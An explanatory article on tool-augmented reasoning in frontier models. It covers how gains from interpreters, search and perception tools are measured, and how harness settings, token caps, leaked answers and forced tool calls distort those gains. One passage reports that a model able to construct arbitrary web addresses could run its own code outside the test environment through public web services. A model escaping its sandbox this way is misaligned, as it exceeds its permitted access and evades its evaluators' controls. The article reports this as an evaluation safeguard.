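# Reliability and interpretability of tool-augmented reasoning in frontier models: what gains from external tools do and do not establish

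## What is tool-augmented reasoning, and what does a gain from tools measure?

In tool-augmented reasoning, a large language model calls other programs while solving a problem and uses their output. These programs, called tools, include Python interpreters, search engines, mathematical proof checkers and programs that estimate distances in photographs. Some researchers call this approach "tool-integrated reasoning".

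Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, score higher on many tests when they can call tools, and developers often publish scores both with and without them. The difference between these scores is hard to interpret because an error-free calculator will raise a model's score even if the model's reasoning has not changed. Geometry is a good field for studying this problem because an experimenter can swap the tool, corrupt its results or run it without a model.

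### One call, step by step

Take a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. What is the radius of the circle through its three corners?

The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and limits. It has already placed a description of a Python interpreter in the model's context, the text from which the model continues. The model starts by writing in prose that the radius equals the product of the three sides divided by four times the area, and that Heron's formula gives the area from the sides alone. It then writes a call, a block in a fixed format that names the tool and contains a few lines of Python. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and passes the code to the interpreter, which computes an area of 84 and a radius of 8.125. The harness adds the radius, called the return, to the context, and the model continues writing. It may give 8.125 as its answer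 at once. A more careful model might first confirm that the circle's diameter, 16.25, is at least as long as the longest side, as it must be.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The customer's application executes requests for what Anthropic calls client tools, and Anthropic's servers execute requests for server tools. The triangle problem needs only one round, but longer tasks repeat the loop. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report released with that model in September 2026, reports averages of roughly 20 to 26 model turns per run on Toolathlon, a test of 108 tasks in office work, online commerce, data analysis and web research. The required format and the back-and-forth turns make up the calling procedure, which takes up room in the context whatever the tool computes.

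In the triangle question, the model chose the formula and the interpreter did the arithmetic. If the model had divided the area by half the perimeter, which gives the radius of the inscribed circle, the interpreter would have returned 4 just as exactly, and the answer would have been wrong. To find the fault, an evaluator can look at the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote on the way to its answer, and at the tool log, which is the harness's own record of calls and returns. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what in fact produced the answer, and they need experiments to test whether it does.

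### What a return is worth

Tools differ in how far a model can rely on their output. Apart from rounding, a code interpreter computes exactly what the program specifies, so its output is as good as the program. A geometry deduction engine is similar. It starts from stated facts about a figure (for example, that two lines are parallel or that four points lie on a circle) and applies fixed rules until nothing new follows. If the rules are correct, every statement it returns follows from those facts, so any mistake must come from translating the problem into them incorrectly.

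A proof checker reads a complete proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Acceptance establishes that the formal statement holds, but the checker cannot determine whether that statement matches the original question. People and models can now produce very large proofs in this form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

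Perception tools are usually trained models themselves, and they can return a wrong answer even when the request is good. A depth estimator assigns a distance to each pixel of a photograph, a segmentation tool marks the pixels that belong to one object, and a pose estimator gives an object's position and orientation. A returned distance of "2.3 metres" is an estimate, even though it looks like a measurement, and the model using the tool has to decide how much to rely on it.

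Search returns what other people have written, which may be true, out of date or false, and may include the answers to the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across dozens of subjects, it blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases as incorrect. It also had to restrict the tool that fetches web pages, because internal testing had shown that a model free to construct any web address could run its own code outside the test environment by sending it through public web services. A test described as giving a model "web access" may therefore also let it execute code.

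### Origins and current practice

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 did much to shape tool-augmented reasoning. In ReAct (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted a model to alternate written thoughts with actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and gave it each result before its next thought. In PAL (2022), by Luyu Gao and colleagues, the model wrote its solution to a word problem as a Python program, and an interpreter ran it to calculate the answer. In Toolformer (2023), Timo Schick and colleagues trained a model to use tools. The model inserted trial tool calls into ordinary text, then learned from the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict.

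Frontier models of late 2026 can use several kinds of tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists, among others, web and file search, a code interpreter, a command-line shell on OpenAI's machines and control of a computer's screen. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes asynchronous calls, which let the model keep reasoning, call other tools or answer part of the request while the application runs a slow tool. Models can also hand work to subagents, which are further model instances that work in parallel. In one of Anthropic's test harnesses, a lead model starts subagents through a tool and receives their results as messages. Those results come from another model's reasoning, so whether a subagent counts as a tool or as part of the model depends on how the terms are defined.

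### The tool gap

Tool-free accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the harness offers no tools. Tool-available accuracy is the share the same model answers correctly when the harness does offer them, whether or not the model makes a call. The tool gap is tool-available accuracy minus tool-free accuracy, in percentage points. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports pairs of scores that run from no gap at all to a doubling:

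| Test | Task | Tools offered | Without tools | With tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Web search and fetch, code | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 |
| Chartography | Reading values off specialised charts | Code, image cropping | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that rebuilds a machine part from pictures | Code, image cropping | 0.437 | 0.843 | +0.406 |
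| GDP.pdf | Professional questions about long documents | Code, image cropping | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |

BenchCAD's score is the overlap between the model's solid and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and GDP.pdf's is the share of grading criteria that an answer meets. These two scores are not strictly accuracies, but the subtraction works the same way.

Tools can also clearly lower accuracy. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on six question sets with and without tools. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, tools raised accuracy by an average of 25.9 points. On SQuAD v2, where the model has to notice that some questions have no answer, they lowered it by an average of 7.4 points. The effect varied considerably between models. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o gained 30.8 points with tools, while the much newer GPT-5.4 lost 5.8.

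### Two systems, one model

A gain from tools is a difference between two systems, a model in a harness without tools and the same model in a harness with them, so it isn't a property of the model alone. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) defines a tool-integrated model as a pair made up of a language model and an outside program. Its proof that tools extend what is possible uses the same language model on both sides, so the added ability comes from access to the program and not from any change in the model. For example, suppose the answer to a question is a string of *m* random bits, produced by a function whose output nobody can predict. The pair can call the function and copy the string. The model alone has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^−*m*, which is about one in a million for 20 bits.

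The same proof relies on the fact that a model with a tool can do anything the model can do alone, since it can leave the tool unused. Having that option does not guarantee that the model will score at least as well with the tool as without it. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 68.4% of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems without tools and 60.0% when it could use a code interpreter.

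The harness also affects the score. OfficeQA Pro consists of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5. Databricks, the company behind the test, supplied them as images and measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so most of what changed between the two measurements was outside the model. Comparisons with and without tools have the same problem. For the GDP.pdf row in the table, the tool-free harness encoded the documents into the request and truncated any that exceeded a size limit, while the harness with tools provided the file in a working environment. Reading the −0.3 as the effect of tools alone assumes that this difference did not matter.

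### Four claims that a gain might support

People who cite a gain from tools may mean that the system solves more problems, that the model uses the tool well, that its reasoning is sound, or that the ability will carry over to other tools and tasks.

The gap is direct evidence that the system solves more problems with tools, provided it is large enough to rule out luck. Chartography's 43.6-point gap is large enough, but the gap on ArXivMath may not be. Anthropic ran that set of 49 research-level problems four times each, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went from 91.33% to 93.88% with tools, or five more correct attempts out of 196. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of questions. From the larger question sets, Li and colleagues kept only the 500 that were hardest for a small model without tools, because easy questions reveal little about tool use. The gaps they report might be quite different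 on the full sets.

Skill with the tool is harder to infer from the gain. On Chartography, Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.6% without tools to 83.0% with them, a gain of 53.4 points, compared with 43.6 for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 gained more because it started from a lower score, and it still scored below Fable 5.1 with tools, so its larger gain doesn't show that it uses tools better. Measuring skill requires examining the tool calls themselves. Li and colleagues check whether what the tools returned supports the final answer, and they compute an efficiency score, the average quality of an answer divided by the number of calls used to produce it. Formulas that split the gain into parts go further toward measuring skill.

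Reasoning is sound when its steps justify the conclusion, but a conclusion can be correct even when the reasoning is unsound. Below are two invented solutions to the problem of finding the largest area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 20.

Suppose two models are asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with perimeter 20. One uses Python to calculate the area for every whole-number width from 1 to 9 and answers 25, the largest value it finds. The other writes the area as *w*(10 − *w*), where *w* is the width, and rearranges this to 25 − (*w* − 5)². Since a square is never negative, the area cannot exceed 25, and it equals 25 when *w* = 5.

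Both answers are correct and Python ran the search correctly, but the search did not test a width of 4.7 or show that it could be skipped. With a perimeter of 22, the same search would return 30, from a 5 by 6 rectangle, while the true maximum is 30.25, from a square with sides of 5.5. The algebra would still give the correct maximum.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reports a case in which a model without tools derived the minimum of an expression step by step. With a code interpreter, the same model searched for the minimum numerically over several calls. Both solutions reached the correct answer, so a test that grades only final answers would score them the same. Under the paper's definition, a model does nothing wrong if it uses Python to evaluate a determinant and supplies the derivation around it. A numerical search can also be decent evidence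 for a number, which may be all an engineer needs, but it is not a proof. If a gain from tools consisted of such answers, it would not be evidence of sound reasoning.

The claim that a gain will carry over to other tools and tasks goes furthest beyond the data, because the gain was measured with one set of tools on one set of tasks. SearchR1, one of the systems Li and colleagues tested, was specially trained to use search. With tools available, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 8.0% to 70.8%, one of the largest gains in the study. But its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 22.0% on SQuAD v2, and from 47.6% to 33.4% on grade-school arithmetic, where the tool was a code interpreter.

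## Why do scores rise when tools are switched on?

Switching on a tool usually changes more than one thing. A code interpreter may let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, which is the gain most people have in mind. But the run with tools may also allow longer output, keep more of the model's earlier reasoning, give the model access to web pages that contain the answers, or use a request format that changes its behaviour. Any of these can change a score by several points, and some have changed scores by far more.

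### Solutions that do not fit in text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lin and Xu call a complete solution text a trajectory. A model's support is the set of trajectories that it produces with a probability above zero. Since almost any text has some tiny probability, they also use a stricter notion, the empirical support, which contains only trajectories whose probability is at least a chosen threshold ε.

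The idea comes from a debate about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks the model's attempts right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Fang Wu and colleagues had proved that such training cannot give a model a solution it had no chance of producing beforehand, a limit they call the "invisible leash". A model with a tool can produce solutions beyond this limit. In the example of the 20 random bits, suppose the model writes a certain correct solution half the time when it has the tool. Without the tool it has to guess the string, so it writes that solution about once in two million attempts. If ε is one in a thousand, the solution is in the empirical support only when the model has the tool.

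Few test questions ask for random bits, so Lin and Xu's other argument, about token budgets, matters more in practice. Suppose every solution must fit within a fixed token budget that covers the question, the model's text and the tool's output. Lin and Xu count an algorithm as feasible for a model if at least one solution that uses it fits the budget. Any algorithm that is feasible in text is also feasible with a tool, but the reverse fails for algorithms that repeat a step many times. A Python loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, about the same as a loop over ten, whereas a model working in text has to write out every step. Whatever the budget, some problems are too large to work through in text but still fit as a program.

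One of their geometry examples illustrates the argument well, and also its limit. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, with *a* and *b* different, and its corners lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. For how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers from 1 to 100, can such a polygon exist? Writing *x* for *a*/(*a* + *b*), the model derived the condition

*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

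and had Python test all 10,000 pairs for a solution between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The program returned 940, which is correct. Written out in text, 10,000 such tests would run far past the 16,384 tokens that Lin and Xu allowed for a response.

A person can get 940 without any search, though. The left side equals *n*π/6 at *x* = 0 and *m*π/6 at *x* = 1, and its graph curves upwards in between. Together with a check of the borderline cases, this shows that the graph crosses π exactly when one of the two numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The budget argument is about algorithms, so it puts the 10,000-pair search out of reach in text but doesn't rule out a short solution like this one. Experiments are needed to find out how often a short solution exists and how often a model finds it.

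### Many attempts at the same problem

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. They compared it with a text-only model on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Generating only *k* attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a correct one. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, give this chance as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), which is then averaged over the problems. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a problem with 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is about 53%.

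| Test | Problems | Pass@1, text | Pass@1, Python | Pass@256, text | Pass@256, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

If the interpreter only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the text-only model would catch up given enough attempts. It nearly does on the AIME, an American school competition, where after 256 attempts it trails by two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512, a selection of very hard competition problems that a program can grade, is better evidence, and there the gap narrows only from 15.4 points to 13.7 with more attempts. On 15.4% of all the problems, the model with Python succeeded and the text-only model failed all 256 attempts, while the reverse happened on 1.8%.

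The comparison is flawed, however, because the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in these figures was plain Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu point to earlier findings that such training, on text alone, does not raise pass@k at large *k*. Deng and colleagues separated the two factors by comparing four versions of another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without code and with and without reinforcement learning. Code raised pass@k. The versions with reinforcement learning led at small *k*, but those without it matched or overtook them as *k* grew. So the gain that remains after 256 attempts more likely comes from the interpreter than from reinforcement learning, at least for small models.

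Pass@256 is also a generous measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But Deng and colleagues read a random sample of outputs and found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers, which makes luck less of a concern.

The interpreter may help with more than calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (no computation would solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). As expected, the model with Python had its largest advantage at the top of the scale, but an advantage of about 9% remained at the bottom. In some of those cases, the model used code to test conjectures. It computed a few examples, noticed a pattern or dropped a bad idea, and returned to algebra. Code could plausibly help with abstract problems in this way, but the 9% comes from the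 same uneven comparison, and some of it may be due to training.

### Where tools helped on spatial tasks, and where they did not

In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (2026) tested three much larger models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Their benchmark, SCBench, has 22 tasks with 285 subtasks. Nearly all require output that a program can check, such as coordinates or a list of edges. In the runs with tools, each model had its provider's Python interpreter and web search.

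Vira and Harris sort the tasks into three groups. In axiomatic tasks, the model must give exact facts that follow from stated rules, such as which edges a figure must contain given the labels at its corners. In constructive tasks, it must produce an object that meets several conditions at once, such as the union of intersecting solids. In planning tasks, it must give a series of actions, and a simulator computes the result. The table gives accuracy without tools, with the change from tools in brackets.

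| Model | Axiomatic (75 subtasks) | Constructive (171) | Planning (39) | All (285) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.3% (+6.7) | 30.2% (+4.3) | 27.5% (−7.8) | 34.9% (+3.2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.3% (−6.7) | 51.4% (+12.3) | 39.0% (+23.6) | 57.6% (+8.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% (−4.0) | 51.9% (+15.0) | 50.0% (−8.3) | 57.6% (+6.8) |

The largest gain common to all three models came on Delaunay triangulation, which joins a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The models solved between 4% and 16% of the 25 subtasks without tools, and between 40% and 64% with them. Standard Python libraries have a function that does this, so the model only has to recognise the task and pass the points to the function. According to Vira and Harris, the library call bypasses the reasoning about circles that the models get wrong on their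 own.

That single task accounts for much of the overall result. The published scores for each task imply that, without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lose nearly 2 points from tools instead of gaining 3.2, and GPT-5.2 would gain about 3 points instead of 6.8. Even that smaller gain depends on one other task, about the shadows of tetrahedra, on which GPT-5.2 rose from 4.7% to 73.2%. Gemini's large planning gain comes mostly from a task called Hyper-Snake, on which it rose by 59.3 points while the other two models each lost more than 11. The averages combine a few very large gains, mostly on tasks where a program can do nearly all of the work, with small changes in both directions on other tasks.

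Some of the losses are too small to support a conclusion. On the axiomatic tasks, Gemini's loss is five subtasks, all from one task, and GPT-5.2's is three, and each model attempted each subtask only once. Vira and Harris cite these tasks when they suggest that the overhead of tools may displace reasoning that already works. Testing whether the calling procedure itself lowers accuracy would take an experiment designed for it.

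On Terrain Levelling, all three models scored zero with and without tools. The outcome depends on how the ground changes over several steps. The models could not query the simulator that determines those changes, and an interpreter is of little use when a model can't identify what to simulate.

Tools also changed how models failed. Vira and Harris had another OpenAI model classify the low-scoring attempts. It classified 68% of GPT-5.2's low-scoring attempts without tools as declining the task or returning an empty answer, compared with 44% with tools. In one Delaunay subtask, a model judged the problem computationally infeasible and returned no triangles. Part of a gain from tools may therefore come from models attempting tasks they would otherwise abandon as too long, which fits the token-budget argument quite well.

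### More tokens and more turns

Allowing longer output can raise a score even without tools. Vira and Harris ran the axiomatic tasks without tools under different output caps. GPT-5.2 scored 4% with a cap of 1,024 tokens and 76% with a cap of 32,768, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12% to 55% over nearly the same range. Roughly doubling the cap again produced no further gain. If an evaluator ran the test without tools under a tight cap and the test with tools under a loose one, the difference in caps could account for the whole gap in scores. If both caps were above 32,768 tokens, the difference could account for hardly any of the gap on these tasks.

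Extra turns are a weaker explanation. In a further experiment, Lin and Xu trained the model with an incentive to call Python early. Its first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change measurably.

### A harness that suits the model

Changing the harness can raise a score by tens of points without adding a tool. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of its models' poor early performance to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When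 OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older history summarised (which it calls compaction), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted harness preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. At the low setting for reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

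The two harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model, and neither adds a code interpreter or a search engine, so tools don't explain the difference of almost 30 points. But if a developer compared a bare harness without tools to its own harness with tools, readers would probably attribute the entire difference in scores to the tools.

OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair. The choice can change the ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard harness as 79%, which is above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% but well below the 100% that Astra scored with adapted settings. The adapted score is more useful for choosing a product, provided the product runs that way.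 A common harness is better for comparing models, although it isn't neutral either, because it penalises a model trained to rely on retained reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, must account for a good part of the 99.9% score on the public games, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same two settings. With the standard harness, the score also rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the case. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9%, however, would count the change of harness as progress in the model.

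### Answers found by search

Lin and Xu extend their support argument to search engines. Without search, a model would have to guess the contents of a retrieved passage token by token, so search lets it reach new solutions. The argument also applies when the passage is the answer key. A leaked answer extends what the system can produce, in exactly the sense of the proof, but provides no evidence of reasoning.

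Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 65.0% with them. The comparison is fairly careful because Anthropic took precautions against leaked answers. It marked answers wrong when it confirmed that the model had retrieved them, which may even be slightly too strict, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. To measure the leakage, an evaluator would need to run the same model on the same questions without the precautions and compare the scores. Even that would give a low estimate, because pages missing from the block list would leak answers in both runs.

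Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools. This is 13.3 points above Fable 5.1's 60.9% without tools, but that gap mixes the effect of tools with the effect of a better model. Models have improved a lot on this exam without any tools. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives the older Claude Opus 4.7's score without tools as 46.9%. That is 14 points below Fable 5.1, more than three times the difference that tools made to Fable 5.1's score.

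Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* avoids the problem by running HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the exam, without tools. The company's October 2026 announcement of version 5 of its index reports a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. That score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 74.2% either, because both the questions and the model are different.

When a benchmark's questions are unpublished, a model can be allowed to search without finding an answer key, at least until someone posts the solutions. TheoPhysEval consists of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write scripts, gave the correct final answer to 98% of them at an average cost of under $3 per problem.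 The system may well have found useful methods in published papers, as physicists do. The result is strong evidence about the whole system, but it does not measure the tool gap, which would require the same model's score without search and scripts.

### Settings that change the model's behaviour

Even the way a model submits its answer can affect its score. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) asks models to calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households. PolicyEngine required many of the models to answer by calling a tool that computes nothing and works like a form to be filled in. Forcing this call switched off extended thinking, the reasoning that a Claude model writes before it answers. AWS's developer documentation page *Extended thinking* lists forced tool calls and extended thinking as incompatible.

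Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% when PolicyEngine forced the tool call and 90.0% when the call was optional, which moved it from 20th place to 10th. Claude Fable 5.1 is a useful check because it rejects forced calls and was reasoning in both of its runs. It scored 90.8% with plain structured text and 91.7% with the optional tool call. The change in format raised its score by only 0.9 points, which suggests that most of Opus 5's 6-point gain came from reasoning being turned back on.

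If the evaluator forces a tool call only in the run with tools, the comparison could hide a real gain. The tool's benefit and the loss of thinking partly cancel out, so a tool that helps may seem useless or harmful.

### How evaluators can remove the incidental causes

The simplest way to control for token budget is to give the runs with and without tools the same token limit and count the tool's output toward it. One limit may not be enough, because a fixed cap restricts long text solutions more than short programs. Lin and Xu capped every response at 16,384 tokens, and a gap at that cap could shrink at a higher one. Running both versions at several limits, as Vira and Harris did for the tool-free runs, shows whether the text-only score has levelled off. If it has and a gap remains, a shortage of tokens does not explain the gap.

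The runs with and without the tool should use the same harness in every other respect. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Measuring how much the code contributed would require a PRO-LONG run with only code execution disabled.

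When models can search the web, evaluators need to block sources that may contain the answers and check the transcripts, or use unpublished questions. Switching on one tool at a time also helps. Vira and Harris offered Python and web search together, so their scores alone cannot rule out that search contributed to some of the gains. A run with only a Python interpreter and no internet access would settle whether it did.

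Settings are the easiest to deal with, because evaluators mostly have to publish them. For each of the nine tests in its main index, Artificial Analysis states whether the model had tools. Six of the tests allow tools and make up 70% of the index, so a model's overall score is largely a score with tools. ARC Prize labels its two harnesses on the leaderboard. PolicyEngine shows the optional-call scores beside the original ones and plans to make the call optional for every model in its next version.

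## How can a gain be divided between the tool, the calling procedure and the model?

A gap between results with and without tools can remain even after an evaluator has matched the token limits, the settings and the rest of the harness. That gap combines the contribution of what the tool returns, the loss from the calling procedure, and how well the model handles both. Two papers from 2026 break the gap down differently. One adds the parts of tool use one at a time and measures accuracy after each addition. The other compares the answers to each question with and without tools, and counts how many questions the model gets right only with tools and how many only without them.

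### Adding tool use one piece at a time

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. They presented each problem once as written and four more times with distracting sentences added, such as a remark about another seller.

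The researchers also used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The models had only a calculator on GSM8K, but on HotpotQA they could also search the passages, read sentences from them and compare values. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy under four conditions and the change from the row above.

| Condition | What the model does | GSM8K | Change | HotpotQA | Change |
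|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Writes out its steps, with no tools | 90.72% | | 87.06% | |
| Format only | Follows the function-call style of prompt, with no tools | 86.76% | −3.96 | 85.66% | −1.40 |
| Empty calls | Calls tools that return nothing useful | 48.84% | −37.92 | 84.87% | −0.79 |
| Real tools | Calls tools that work | 76.60% | +27.76 | 86.44% | +1.57 |

The tool gap is the sum of the three changes:

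real tools − plain reasoning = (format only − plain reasoning) + (empty calls − format only) + (real tools − empty calls)

For GSM8K this gives −3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12 points. Zhang and colleagues read the three terms as the loss from the format, the loss from the calling procedure and the gain from running the tool. On their reading, the calling procedure loses more points than the calculator gains. They call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax".

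The sum always balances because each of the two middle scores is added once and subtracted once, so it would balance even if the empty-call condition measured the wrong thing. That seems to be partly the case. The prompt for the tool-using agent requires the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. If the calculator returns nothing useful, a model that follows the prompt has no way to get a number. The prompt also requires the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards, whereas the plain-reasoning prompt requires the working first. Working written after the answer can't help to produce it. The 37.92 points therefore include the effects of banning mental arithmetic and of changing the order of answer and working, as well as the effect of making calls.

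One of the paper's experiments suggests that some of the loss comes from missing written reasoning. When Qwen3-4B was about to give its final answer, a small classifier could send it back for another tool call, which raised its accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems from 50.64% to 69.12%. Prompting it to reason in words before that call raised accuracy further, to 74.88%. But GPT-4.1-mini recovered less than 5% of its gap in the same way, so missing written reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

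The distracting sentences matter less than the paper's framing suggests. GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.8 points lower with the calculator than without it on the unaltered problems, and 12.6 to 15.0 points lower on the problems with distracting sentences.

### Handing the model the right answer

In a further condition, the calculator returns the correct final answer to the problem, whatever the model requests. Researchers call such a source an oracle. If a model still fails, an inaccurate tool can't be the cause.

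With oracle returns, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24% on GSM8K, 5.64 points higher than with the real calculator but 8.48 points lower than with plain reasoning. The Qwen3 models gained much more from oracle returns. The smaller one rose from 52.08% with the real calculator to 89.20%, and the larger from 75.76% to 93.40%, both a few points above their plain-reasoning scores.

The oracle has a flaw, however, that could explain part of GPT-4.1-mini's result. Suppose the model solves Natalia's problem in two steps and first sends 48 ÷ 2. The oracle returns 72, the final total, instead of 24. If the model uses 72 as the sales for May, it will add 48 and answer 120. The oracle is therefore a fair upper limit only for a model that sends the whole calculation in one call. GPT-4.1-mini's lowest oracle score, 76.4%, came on the version of the problems where it called the calculator most often, 2.15 times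 per problem, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### How much of the gain was new?

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the real tool helped the model solve anything it couldn't solve alone. They count an attempt as tool-benefited if the model was right with the real tool and wrong with empty calls. The overlap ratio is the share of these that the model also got right by plain reasoning.

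On GSM8K, 780 of GPT-4.1-mini's 2,500 attempts were tool-benefited, meaning they were right with the calculator and wrong with empty calls. Plain reasoning had solved 744 of those 780 (95.4%), so the calculator's gain of 27.76 points came almost entirely from restoring correct answers that were lost with the empty calls. Only 36 attempts, 1.4% of the total, were right with the calculator and wrong in both other conditions.

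On HotpotQA the overlap was much lower, at 56.1% (32 of 57). The paper takes this as a sign that retrieval tools give more genuine help than a calculator does. But the other 25 attempts are also 1.4% of the 1,785 total. The overlap was lower because empty calls had broken very few attempts on HotpotQA, which left little to repair.

The losses on HotpotQA may have been small because the passages were already in the model's context, so a model whose search returned nothing could still read them. The paper adds that one wrong step ruins a chain of arithmetic, whereas a model answering a factual question has more room to recover. Neither explanation guarantees a small loss, since empty calls lowered Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA score by 14.23 points, and the working tools then raised it by slightly more than that.

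### Counting the questions gained and lost

The other way of dividing the gap doesn't require a disabled tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, gave models a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They tested each model with and without the tool, then sorted the questions by what had changed and whether the model had called it.

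Take an invented test of 100 questions, of which a model answers 60 correctly without tools. When the tool is available, some answers change:

| Change in the answer | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 14 | 2 |
| From right to wrong | 5 | 1 |

The model now has 60 + 14 + 2 − 5 − 1 = 70 correct answers, so the tool gap is +10. Ma and colleagues name the two changes in the left-hand column call gain and call harm. They name the other two schema gain and schema harm, after the schema, the description of the tool in the model's context. In the three schema cases, the model never used the tool, but its answer still changed when the description was there.

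Each of the four terms is a product of three quantities. Suppose the model called the tool on 28 of the 40 questions it had failed, and half of those calls led to a correct answer. The call gain is then 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.14, or 14 questions in 100. Now suppose a newer version of the model solves 80 of the 100 questions alone, and calls the tool and succeeds with it at the same rates on the other 20. Its call gain is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.07, half the earlier gain, even though it uses the tool as well as before.

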